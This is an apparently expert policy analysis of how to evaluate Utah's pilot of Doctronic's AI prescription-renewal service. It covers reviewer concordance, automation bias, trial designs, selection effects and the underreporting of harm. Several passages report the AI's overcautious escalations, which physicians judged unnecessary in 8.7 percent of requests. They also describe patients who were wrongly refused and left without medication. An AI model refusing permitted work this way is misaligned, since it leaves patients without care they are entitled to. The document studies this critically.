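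Concordance can stay high despite such shared mistakes. If, hypothetically, 5 in 100 recommended renewals are wrong, 4 of them because of a record that nobody opened, a careful reviewer will object to only 1. Concordance is then 99 percent, while 4 patients in 100 get a renewal they should not have had. The pilot's risk ratings also leave out mistakes that the AI and the physician share, because Doctronic rated only the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, none of these cases was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

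The reviewers also work for Doctronic. This can affect even honest reviewers, because they know that their employer's progress to the next phase depends partly on how often they agree with its product. The state has responded with an independent evaluation that, according to its slides, includes "third-party validation of reported data". If the evaluators only check that Doctronic counted correctly, they will reproduce the same physicians' verdicts. To learn more, they need to have outside physicians judge a sample of the cases afresh, with the full chart for each.

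*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, is another reason for caution. A reviewer can approve a finished recommendation in seconds, but finding a reason to object takes work. Utah's draft law addresses part of this problem. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft does not count a review as meaningful if the clinician has too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the case. Some of the reviews behind Doctronic's figures might fail that test if the physicians had no access to the patient's chart.

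Doctors may also have legal reasons to go along with an AI. Nonalgorithmic reports a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. 56.3 percent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 72.9 percent did when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who knows this will hesitate to overrule an AI that flags a problem. In Doctronic's data, this would push physicians to call escalations justified, so the finding that 31 percent of them were overcautious is probably not an exaggeration. The effect of fear of a lawsuit on physicians is harder to predict when the AI recommends renewal.

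An evaluator can measure deference directly by adding a few altered requests to the physician reviewers' queue, each with a serious problem and a recommendation to renew. If the reviewers catch only 6 out of 10, their agreement on real cases is weak evidence that those renewals were right. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones, and the system must keep the test prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy.

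### The physicians' objection and the state's position

On June 25, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, wrote to Utah's medical board about the pilot. It argued that concordance rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe for independent clinical use". It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness. It wrote that an evaluation should examine whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or affects underserved groups differently.

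The college addressed its letter to the board and copied Zach Boyd, the AI office's director. The state gave its position on the same issues in other exchanges with the board. When the board asked for a suspension in April, officials replied that physicians would review every recommendation in the first phase. In their slides, they added that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, that most disagreements carried mild risk, and that an outside evaluation had begun.

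These points give some reassurance about patients in the first phase. The college's main worry is what happens once physicians stop checking in advance, and the state has a better response to that than the arguments it stressed. If the AI and a telehealth doctor make the same mistakes with the same information, a patient is no worse off when the AI decides alone. Agreement between the AI and doctors could support that argument if the doctors decided independently. It still would not show that the AI does as well as a clinician who has the patient's chart and uses it.

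Using agreement as a target also carries a risk. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians called some escalations overcautious. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but it could also let through more cases that needed a physician. If the company adjusts the software until it matches its reviewers, a higher concordance rate will partly measure how well the software imitates them, including their mistakes. The office seems aware of this risk, and wrote in its data sheet that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution.

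### Outcomes closer to patients' health

The benchmarks in Doctronic's contract mostly describe how the service runs. They cover the AI's approval rate, concordance, technical success, requests for a human, customer satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. None is a health outcome, although the company must report any harm it learns of and promises a yearly review of clinical outcomes. Because patients and doctors do not report all harm, the state also needs someone to actively measure outcomes.

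| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed contraindications (reasons why a patient should not take the drug) | Outside physicians read the full chart for a random sample of renewals | The chart may be incomplete |
| Hospital and emergency visits | Researchers link patients to hospital or insurance records for the next 90 to 180 days | Most visits have nothing to do with the renewed drug |
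| Adherence | Researchers use pharmacy records to count the days on which the patient had the drug | Patients may collect pills and not take them |
| Wrongful refusals | Outside physicians review a sample of refused, escalated and abandoned requests | People who give up early leave little information |

Adherence is central to the case for the pilot. The company and the state both cite an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. If the deaths divide in the same proportion, friction would account for about 37,500 a year. But Pavelle's examples of friction include patients who cannot afford their drugs, which a $4 renewal does not make cheaper. The national estimate shows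 why an effective service could matter, but to show that this one is effective, the state would have to find that the pilot's patients spend fewer days without their drugs than they otherwise would have.

Adherence also has to be read alongside missed contraindications, because software that approved every request would probably produce excellent adherence, including among patients who should stop taking the drug. The fairest measure would count days without medication only among patients for whom outside physicians think the drug is still appropriate.

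Wrongful refusals also matter, because the easiest way to avoid bad renewals is to renew very little. Overcautious escalations made up 8.7 percent of requests in the first five months, but how much they harmed patients depends on what happened next. Axios reports that a patient whom the bot finds ineligible can get a code for a free video visit with a doctor. Overcaution does little harm if most of these patients get their drug the same day. But if many never book the visit, some will run out of medication, and the pilot should count those who do.

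### Choosing a comparator

None of these outcomes means much without a comparator. If 3 percent of AI renewals turn out to be inappropriate, the AI has done worse than clinicians who get 1 percent wrong but better than clinicians who get 6 percent wrong.

Doctronic's founders prefer to compare the AI with no treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes a blog post in which they ask whether AI is "safer than what we have now". They describe the current situation as patients going without medication because they cannot get a timely renewal. This comparison is right for patients who would otherwise have gone without, but too generous to the AI for those who could have messaged their doctor. The service probably attracts both kinds, and Doctronic could ask people when they sign up what they would otherwise have done.

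The state compares the AI with ordinary renewals, which clinicians often make with little information. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* supports this view, describing emailed renewal requests as unpaid work on top of an already crushing load. The AI may be better informed in some respects, because it is supposed to question every patient, while a clinician working through a queue of requests may ask nothing. The office has also heard anecdotal reports that the AI takes a more thorough history.

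But there is little evidence for the comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. Ordinary care also has safeguards that the AI lacks. A clinician with doubts can usually open the patient's chart, and a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, as one pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) notes. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the patient's own doctor gets no alert when Doctronic renews a drug, although the company updates the prescription record that other doctors can consult.

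Even if clinicians often have as little information as the AI does, its decisions may still be less safe than theirs, because the AI and the clinicians may use that information very differently. To compare their safety, Utah would also have to measure mistakes in ordinary care. Outside physicians could review a few hundred recent renewals from Utah clinics alongside the full charts, apply the same criteria they use for Doctronic's renewals, and count the mistakes in each group.

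### What different study designs can establish

| Design | How it would work for renewals | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Compare each patient's days without medication before and after joining | Whether things changed for users | They might have changed anyway |
| Matched controls | Compare each user with a similar patient who renewed elsewhere | Whether similar patients had different outcomes | Users may differ in ways that no record captures |
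| Blinded double review | Have two outside physicians judge each request without seeing the AI's answer | Whether the AI's decisions are sound | Provides no information about what happens to patients |
| Staggered rollout | Open the service in different clinics or counties at dates set by lot | The effect on a whole area's access and hospital use | Needs many places, and other things change over time |
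| Randomized access | Assign patients by lot to the AI or to ordinary renewal | Whether the AI causes better or worse outcomes | Rare harms require many patients |

A before-and-after comparison would be especially misleading here. People tend to look for a renewal service when they have run out of pills or are about to. Their record just before joining is therefore likely to be unusually bad, and it would probably improve the next month even if they had called their doctor instead. Matched controls help if they had also just run out, but they cannot remove every difference between people who choose an AI service and people who don't. The office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among users.

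Blinded double review is the most useful improvement Utah could make quickly. Two physicians would each read the request and the full chart and write down their own decision before seeing the AI's. A third physician would settle every disagreement between the two, even when one of them agrees with the AI. This would remove the one-sidedness of Doctronic's procedure and much of the automation bias. Doctors may also welcome it for legal reasons. Nonalgorithmic reports another experiment in which about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

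A staggered rollout would suit a state that has decided to expand the service but cannot do it everywhere at once. Utah's pilot already moves groups of drugs forward at different times, but this is a poor substitute because the timing depends on how quickly each group reaches 250 filled prescriptions. Common drugs will tend to advance first, so comparing early and late groups would partly mean comparing common and uncommon drugs. If a state instead chose by lottery which clinics started first, it could much more easily attribute differences between early and late clinics to the AI.

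### A feasible randomized trial

Utah could run a trial with a network of clinics that already handles many renewal requests. Adults would be eligible if they had taken the same blood-pressure or cholesterol drug for at least a year and their prescription was about to expire. Those who agreed to take part would be randomly assigned to one of two groups for the whole trial. In one group, the AI would handle renewals with the same information it would have under a permanent law. The other group's requests would go through the clinic's usual queue.

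The researchers would count all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned, including those whom the AI escalated and those who gave up halfway. Removing these patients would leave the AI's group with the easy cases. Physicians could still review the AI's renewals within a day or so and cancel dangerous ones, as long as the researchers still counted those renewals as the AI's mistakes. But physicians would have to stop approving renewals in advance, because otherwise the trial would be testing a physician with an AI assistant.

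The main safety outcome should be inappropriate renewals, judged by outside physicians who read the full charts and do not know which group a patient was in. Serious harm would be a better measure, but comparing its rate between groups could take thousands of patients in each, and Doctronic received only 2,317 requests in nine months. The researchers should still record hospital visits, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if serious harm appears. The main measure of benefit would be the number of days patients go without medication over six months.

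This trial would miss people who have no regular clinic, and they may have the most to gain. To include them, Doctronic could randomize patients on its own platform to either the AI or a free, prompt video visit with a doctor. It already offers such visits to some patients, and nobody would have to go without care for the trial. Comparing the AI with a telehealth doctor is also a stricter test than comparing it with no care.

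AI could easily improve one of the two main outcomes while worsening the other. Suppose patients in the AI group spend four fewer days without their drugs over six months, but 3 percent get an inappropriate renewal, compared with 2 percent in ordinary care. Legislators might reasonably accept this for a cholesterol drug, because a brief gap and a mistaken renewal usually both do little harm. For a blood thinner, a short gap can lead to a stroke and a mistaken renewal to a serious bleed, so legislators would need to know how often each caused harm before deciding.

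## Correcting for who takes part

Even a well-run randomized trial measures results only for the people and places in it. If they differ from those a permanent law would cover, results that are accurate for the pilot may not hold under the law, which is called a *selection effect*. In Utah, a renewal counts toward the AI's record only if the state offered a pilot, a company applied, a patient signed up and passed the checks, and the AI handled the case itself instead of escalating it. Selection at any of these steps can shift the results.

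### States and companies

Doctronic approached Utah with its proposal. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose the state partly for having the "most mature AI sandbox" and partly because its officials were friendly to technology, "data-driven" and collaborative. These reasons suggest that a pilot in Utah will go better than one in an average state, since officials who know how to supervise an AI company should catch problems sooner. According to Medical Economics (2026), Utah plans to publish its results for other states and federal regulators to use, but some of those states will have less experienced staff.

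It is harder to guess whether Utah's results will overstate the benefits for other states. Doctronic's proposal reports that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary-care physicians in at least some areas, and a state with more doctors would have less to gain. But 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, which is within the range of national estimates that the AI office cites, from 9.7 to about 25 percent. Before launch, an evaluator could compare Utah with other states on factors likely to affect the results, such as doctors per resident, patients' ages and the number of officials available to supervise.

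Companies also choose whether to join a pilot, and Utah's entry requirements will tend to keep weak ones out. If a permanent law had looser requirements, the pilots would make AI prescribing look safer than it would be under that law. A state with few requirements can have the opposite problem, because it attracts companies that want to avoid stricter rules, as when Uber moved its self-driving test cars from California to Arizona.

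Companies can leave pilots, too. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets either side end the agreement at any time. If companies with poor early results tend to quit, the average result of the pilots that finish will be too favorable. The state could reveal both kinds of selection by publishing a list of all applicants, including those it refused and those that withdrew, with the reasons. Under the contract, the office treats Doctronic's application as a protected record. Even if it does the same for failed applications, it could still publish how many there were and why they failed.

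### What other pilot sites have shown

The first sites to test a program can give misleading results. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied letters from the company Opower that give households energy-saving tips and compare their electricity use with their neighbors'. Electric utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. The letters cut electricity use by an average of about 1.7 percent in the first ten trials and 1.26 percent in the next 101, or about a quarter less.

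Much of this gap came from which utilities joined early and which customers they started with. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with heavy users of electricity, who had more to save. For-profit utilities tended to wait, and their customers responded less. Households' own choices about taking part did not cause the gap, because the utilities sent the letters by default and only about 0.6 percent of recipients opted out in the first year.

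As Allcott points out, it makes sense to begin with the people most likely to respond when capacity is limited. But it is a mistake to treat their results as typical. Ten separate trials were not enough to prevent that mistake, and Utah has published results from only one renewal pilot.

Allcott also describes a medical example, which is closer to prescribing than energy letters are. In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a diseased artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. After the trials showed that the operation was relatively effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients there. Using the same software everywhere would remove one source of variation, but the physicians who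 take over escalated cases would still differ from place to place.

The largest study of government pilots comes from China, where ministries often try a policy in a few localities before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2021) covers 633 such experiments from 1980 to 2020 and compares economic output per person in the test sites and other localities the year before each experiment began. The test sites were richer on average in 80.7 percent of the experiments. In 50.5 percent, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the sites were representative, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected by chance. Test sites were less representative when localities could volunteer than when the central government assigned them. American pilots may have the same problem, since both the states and the companies volunteer.

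Local officials in China also worked unusually hard to make the experiments succeed. Local governments raised spending in the relevant policy area by roughly 5 percent during an experiment, but other places made no similar increase when the policy went national. Officials had a career incentive to try, because taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 percent higher chance of promotion, while taking part in a failed one was not associated with any increase.

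Utah's first prescribing pilot probably benefits from similar effort. Doctronic pays for every identity check and promised to train its physicians for the program, and the office receives monthly reports. A general law could bring in dozens of companies, each getting less attention from the state. Utah should therefore record how many hours physicians and officials spend per 100 renewals, so other states know how much work went into the results.

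Decision-makers may not allow for all this themselves. Wang and Yang found that when test sites received unexpected land revenue during an experiment, the policy was more likely to become national, although the money had nothing to do with how well the policy worked. But they also cite research that found only limited selection of this kind among the US states that lead in policy innovation. Utah therefore can't use the Chinese figures to estimate the bias in its own pilot, though Oskowitz's account leaves little doubt that Doctronic looked for a favorable state.

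### Patients

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is uncertain about safety and effectiveness partly because of the "unknown self-selection bias" among users. This bias could plausibly run in either direction.

People who manage to set up the online account, pass the identity check and photograph the label are probably more comfortable with technology than the average patient, and may also describe their health better in writing. If so, they give the AI better information than other patients would, which makes its results look better.

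But the office also expects the service to attract people who live in rural areas, are between doctors or have no regular doctor. Their conditions may have gone unchecked for longer, which would make the AI's task harder. Patients whose doctors refuse to renew a drug without a blood test also have a special reason to try the AI. Even a few such patients could make a large share of the dangerous requests.

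Repeat use is a good sign for the service, but it complicates the figures further. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" and that many people came back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. A patient who renews four drugs counts four times in a rate per prescription, while someone who had a bad first experience may never return. The state should report results per patient as well as per prescription, and should show first requests separately.

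To find the direction of the bias, researchers could use insurance claims to compare the pilot's users with other Utah adults who take the same drugs. The comparison should cover age, county, number of drugs, recent hospital stays and whether the patient has a regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy plans to measure effects on specific patient populations later. That analysis can wait, but the company has to record patients' characteristics from the start because they would be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

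### The cases the AI keeps

The AI escalated 28 percent of cases in the first five months, and these were probably the harder ones, so its error rate on the other 72 percent is lower than it would have been if it had decided every case.

This matters little if a permanent law requires the same escalation rules, but a lot once the company changes them. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 percent of the 72 cases out of 100 that it keeps. The company then lowers the threshold so that the AI keeps 9 more, and it is wrong in 5 percent of those. Its overall error rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent, although it handles the original cases exactly as before.

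The state can estimate this effect before it allows the change. For each escalated case, the software would record what it would have decided, without acting on it. Outside physicians would then judge a random sample of these cases without seeing the software's answers. If the software does badly on the cases it would no longer escalate, the threshold should stay where it is.

### Reweighting the results

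When the state knows how the pilot's users differ from the people a law would cover, it can adjust for the difference by *reweighting*. It divides users into groups, measures the error rate in each and combines these rates in the proportions expected under the law:

*R* = *r*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂ + … + *r*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *R* is the estimated rate for the target population, *r*₁ is the pilot's rate in the first group, and *s*₁ is that group's share of the target population. The other rates and shares are defined the same way for the remaining groups, and the shares add up to 1.

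Suppose a pilot finds errors in 0.2 percent of renewals for low-risk users and 2 percent for high-risk users. These figures are hypothetical and do not come from Utah's data.

| Group | Error rate in the pilot | Contribution if the mix is 80/20 | Contribution if the mix is 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| High risk | 2.0% | 0.40% | 1.00% |
| All users | | 0.56% | 1.10% |

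If 80 percent of the pilot's renewals were for low-risk users, its reported error rate would be 0.56 percent. If a permanent law led to an even split, the rate would be 1.1 percent, almost twice as high, even with no change in the software.

For the calculation to be accurate, the state has to know each group's share of the target population, and the software and its supervision must stay the same. The pilot also has to include every group, so the formula can't be used for drugs that the state excluded. Within each group, the AI must make errors at the same rate for people outside the pilot as for people in it.

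The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose that high-risk patients who used the pilot report their symptoms well, that those who stayed away report them poorly, and that the AI would make errors in 4 percent of renewals for the poor reporters. If poor reporters made up the high-risk half of the target population, the true error rate would be 2.1 percent instead of 1.1. The pilot's data would not reveal the mistake, because good and poor reporters would have the same age, drugs and diagnoses on file.

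Allcott shows how badly an adjustment can fail. He had data on about 508,000 households from the first ten energy trials, including their electricity use compared with their neighbors', the size of their homes and whether they had electric heating. When he reweighted these households to resemble those at the later sites, the prediction was still 0.41 percentage points too high, about as far off as the unadjusted average. A second method, which extrapolated from the same characteristics, was 0.66 points too high. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had more of them, so this method raised the prediction when it should have lowered it. For a national program, errors of this size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

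In Allcott's data, randomized trials at other sites still predicted a site's results better than a non-randomized comparison at the site itself. Reweighting is worth doing, but officials should treat the result as a rough guide, especially when the pilot has few people in the groups that matter most. In the example, a pilot with 1,000 renewals would include only 200 for high-risk users, with about four errors among them. The true error rate for high-risk users could reasonably be from about 0.5 to 5 percent, so the overall rate for an even split could be between roughly 0.4 and 2.6 percent.

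### Reaching the people who are missing

The first remedy is a complete log of everyone who was eligible and learned of the service, including those who refused, failed a check or gave up halfway. Doctronic's contract specifies monthly figures on the requests that the AI accepted or denied, and on how often physicians reviewed them and agreed. These figures omit people who left before a decision, and there may be many of them. The contract lets the office ask for any other relevant information, so the office could request figures on these people without an amendment.

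The log should also record why people left. The office already wants Doctronic to ask patients why they decline to share their medical records, and the company could ask anyone who abandons a request a similar question. Different reasons imply different biases, because people who distrust AI may be healthy, while people who can't photograph a label may be frail. Researchers could also call a random sample of those who left and ask whether they got their medication some other way.

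Once the state knows who is missing, it can recruit them. If few people over 75 take part, pharmacies could help older patients with the photograph and the account. The state would have to report these patients separately, since someone who had help at a pharmacy counter did not use quite the same service as someone alone at home. In the example above, recruiting 800 high-risk users instead of 200 would roughly halve the uncertainty about their error rate.

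The state could learn more by *randomizing invitations*. An insurer or a group of clinics would list all eligible patients and invite half of them, chosen by lot, to use the AI. Nobody would have to accept. Suppose that 20 percent of the invited patients use it, that nobody else does, and that researchers count the days each patient goes without medication over six months. These numbers are again invented:

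| Group | Average days without medication |
|---|---|
| Invited and used the AI | 3 |
| Invited but did not use it | 11 |
| All invited patients | 9.4 |
| Patients not invited | 10 |

A simple comparison of users with non-users suggests that the AI saves 8 days. But because the invitations were random, about 20 percent of the uninvited patients would also have used the AI if invited. The other 80 percent should average 11 days, like the invited patients who did not use it. For the uninvited patients as a whole to average 10 days, the would-be users must average 6 days without the AI. The AI therefore saves its users 3 days, and the other 5 days come from selection, because the people who signed up were already better at keeping up with their medication.

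This design works only if the invitation changes nothing except whether people use the AI. If it also reminds patients to call their own doctor, the researchers will credit the AI with some of the benefit of those calls. The design is also poor at detecting rare harms, because most invited patients never use the service. It measures the effect on people who accept an invitation, who may differ from those who would use the AI under a permanent law.

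Evaluators can also select sites at random, but they need some authority over them. As Allcott recounts, evaluators of a US job-training program in the 1980s hoped to choose sites at random within groups defined by size, region and program quality. They approached 200 sites, and only 16 agreed. Utah cannot assign other states to a pilot, though it could choose at random among its own counties or clinics.

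With only a few sites, it is usually better to choose them for contrast than at random, because two random sites could easily resemble each other. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, for example, used cities that differed in size and region. For AI prescribing, the most informative second pilot would be in a state quite unlike Utah, including in how it supervises medicine. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as other states with active sandboxes. If Doctronic chooses the next state for the same reasons that it chose Utah, a second good result will be weaker evidence about the rest of the country than it seems.

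### When volunteers are the right people to study

Doctronic could reasonably object to much of this. If a permanent law still lets patients choose whether to use the AI, it will affect people who volunteer, and those are the people the pilot has studied. On this view, the error rate among all Utah adults who take lisinopril is irrelevant, since most of them will never use the AI.

This is a good argument if the same kinds of people volunteer later, but they may not, because early users of a new technology often differ from later ones. Doctronic's contract also forbids it to mention the agreement in advertising without the office's written approval, a limit that would disappear if the law permitted AI renewals in general. With more advertising or a different price, the service could attract patients who are older, sicker or less comfortable with technology than those in the pilot.

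Patients also have to remain free to choose a doctor over the AI. If an insurer charged more for a renewal by a doctor, or a busy clinic sent all its refill requests to the AI, patients who would never have volunteered would become users, and the pilot's results would not describe them. Legislators could prevent this by requiring patients to opt in and guaranteeing a human alternative at the same price. Results from volunteers would then be a much better guide, although the state would still need to watch for changes in the mix of users.

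The argument is weaker when an AI's decisions affect people who never agreed to take part. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but pedestrians and other drivers don't choose to share the road with it, so a pilot has to measure the risk to them wherever the cars will drive.

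## Finding and counting harm

To measure the risk to patients or pedestrians, a state must count injuries. In a pilot, most of that count comes from reports, so it depends on whether somebody noticed the harm, linked it to the AI and told the state. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. There is no reason to doubt this, but it is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because Doctronic's contract does little to uncover harm and most harm from medicines is never reported to a regulator.

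### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule first has to define what must be reported. An *adverse event* is harm to a person during or after an AI decision, whether or not anyone has shown that the AI caused it. Regulators of drug trials use a similarly broad definition, because the person who first hears of a hospital stay rarely knows its cause. A company that can leave out whatever it considers unrelated will probably leave out too much. The rule also has to define "serious". In US drug trials, the term covers death, threats to life, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects, and a state could borrow that list.

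The rule must also specify who reports, to whom and how fast. The deadline should run from when anyone working for the company hears of the event, because otherwise a message about a hospital stay can sit in a customer-support inbox for weeks. The rule should specify what the state will publish, including the number of events under investigation.

Finally, a count of events means little without a denominator. The usual denominator for cars is miles driven. Prescription renewals are easy to count, but their number is somewhat misleading because a 90-day renewal exposes the patient to a possible mistake for three times as long as a 30-day one. Suppose three patients suffer serious harm after 600 renewals. That is one event per 6,000 days of medication if every renewal was for 30 days, but one per 18,000 if every renewal was for 90. Days of medication supplied are a prescribing pilot's closest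 equivalent to miles driven, and Doctronic could calculate them from its own records.

### Utah's two sets of rules

Doctronic's signed contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report any user complaint and any adverse health outcome "resulting from a renewal" by its AI "of which Participant becomes aware". The quoted phrases weaken the duty to report outcomes. The company must decide whether a renewal caused the harm before it has to report the outcome, and it does not have to ask whether any harm has occurred.

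The wording also leaves out harm from a refusal. If the AI refuses to renew a patient's blood thinner and she has a stroke after two weeks without it, no renewal caused the stroke, so the company has to report it only if someone complains. The American College of Physicians warned Utah's medical board that wrongly interrupting a treatment can cause serious harm, just as wrongly continuing one can. A rule that covers only harm from renewals will make software that refuses many of them look safer than it is.

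The contract sets no deadline for reporting an individual event. Information about complaints goes into a monthly report, and harm to users must also appear in the company's final report. The rules for Legion Health appear similar. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists complaints and adverse health outcomes among the contents of the monthly reports.

Utah has since become stricter. In its care-pathway pilots, Nolla Health's AI treats acne and Expect Fitness's AI plans exercises. For these pilots, the FAQ of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a requirement to report severe events within 24 hours and an automatic return to full physician review.

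| | Doctronic's contract | Care-pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | User complaints, and adverse health outcomes resulting from an AI renewal | Critical system failures, data breaches and severe adverse events |
| Deadline for one event | None | 24 hours |
| Immediate consequence | None, though the office may change or end the pilot | Autonomous decisions stop and physicians review every case |
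| Regular reports | Monthly | Monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports |

The new rule is much better because a serious fault could harm many more patients in the month before a regular report. Such rules have legal force because Nolla's signed contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy binds the company to the safety protocol in its proposal. But the FAQ does not define "severe" or specify when the 24 hours begin. If they begin when the company concludes that an event was severe, a slow internal investigation can delay the report indefinitely.

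Utah could fix this with a single rule that gives every pilot the same definition of an event, instead of changing one contract at a time. The state could then compare the pilots. The act that created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told it to make rules on what participants must report (Utah Legislature, 2024). At present the office leaves much of the design to applicants. Its outline for proposals, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks companies how they will monitor adverse events and when they would go back to an earlier phase.

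### From symptom to report

Suppose a 70-year-old man has taken meloxicam, an arthritis painkiller on Doctronic's list, for two years. A hospital blood test in March shows his kidneys are getting weaker, which makes the drug dangerous for him. Nobody explains this to him. In April the AI asks about his health. He says nothing has changed, and the AI renews the prescription for 90 days.

Three weeks later he is tired and his ankles swell. He blames his age, so he may never report the symptoms. If he does see his doctor, the doctor may not connect the swelling with a painkiller. For *Adverse Drug Events in Ambulatory Care* (2003), Gandhi and colleagues surveyed 661 primary-care patients in Boston who had recently received a prescription, and read their charts. They found 51 adverse drug events that better care could have shortened or made milder. The patient had not told the doctor about the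 symptoms in 19 of these cases, and the doctor had failed to respond to the symptoms in the other 32.

The man's doctor may not know about the renewal. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to inform their primary-care doctors.

In week six he goes to an emergency department with kidney failure, and the doctors there stop the meloxicam. They have no particular reason to think of AI. The prescription carries a physician's name, and although Doctronic promises to tell pharmacists that an AI handled the renewal, it doesn't promise to tell hospitals. The contract also exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to give patients a medical record of the encounter. Doctronic logs every decision, but the emergency doctor would have to know the log exists. To the hospital this is an ordinary side effect of a common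 drug, and US doctors generally have no legal duty to report those.

The man himself may suspect the AI. He saw a notice about complaints in April, before he could use the service. If he now looks for where to complain, the state's FAQ directs general concerns to the AI office, complaints about a practitioner to the licensing division, and complaints about deceptive business practices to a third agency. A patient with kidney failure may not know which category his complaint fits.

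If Doctronic does hear of the case, it must judge whether the renewal caused the kidney failure. The patient's kidneys were already failing, so an honest reviewer could blame the disease. Finally, the office has to recognize the report as a safety matter. By the time of its status note, the office had classed some messages as customer-support inquiries unrelated to safety and passed them to Doctronic. It was probably right about those, but it could easily class a message like "I feel worse and can't reach anyone" the same way.

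The case can therefore disappear at six points: with the patient, his doctor, the hospital, the complaint system, the company and the office. If it has a 60 percent chance of getting past each one, fewer than 1 in 20 such harms will appear in the state's count. The true share could be higher because a case can skip several of these points, as when a determined patient writes to the state without involving a hospital.

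Some harm never produces an event that anyone could report. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". A man whose blood pressure stays slightly too high for three years has no specific incident to report, and if he then has a stroke, nobody will trace it to a prescription renewal.

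### How much harm goes unreported

Underreporting on this scale is normal in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with an independent count of reactions. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still 85 percent.

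Reporting was even worse for medical devices. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths and serious injuries that devices may have caused.

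These figures show that a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a pilot has seriously harmed ten patients, and each case has a 15 percent chance of being reported to the state, about the median reporting rate for serious drug reactions. The chance that the state receives no reports is then 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. If each case has a 6 percent chance of being reported, it is 54 percent. Even if every case were reported, a lack of reports from a pilot with only a few hundred patients would not rule out a worrying rate of harm.

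Doctronic's pilot differs from a typical drug in ways that make harm less likely, or more likely to be reported. Physicians still approve every renewal, the company can contact every user, and journalists and a suspicious medical board are watching. But the office's note covered only about three months and drew on two monthly reports. Because it concerned renewals that a physician had approved, it could not show what would happen without that approval.

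Publicity can also make a product look worse than it is. After the FDA approved dabigatran, a new blood thinner, in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. In *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013), Southworth, Reichman and Unger of the FDA used insurance and administrative data to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older drug. Bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported its effects more often because it was new. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients found more major bleeding in the gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths. The agency could not have reached either conclusion by counting reports.

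The same could easily happen with AI prescribing. One widely shared story could bring in dozens of complaints about harms that had always been common with human renewals. Utah could tell a rise in harm from a rise in reporting only if it had looked for harm the same way in AI and human renewals.

### The federal order on crashes

Driverless cars have a stricter reporting rule. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a Standing General Order to more than 100 manufacturers and operators. It covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance that can steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

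This trigger is well designed. The company does not have to decide whether the software caused the crash, and it cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver two seconds earlier. A similar rule for prescriptions would cover every hospital stay or death that the company learns of within, say, 90 days of an AI decision, including a decision to refuse.

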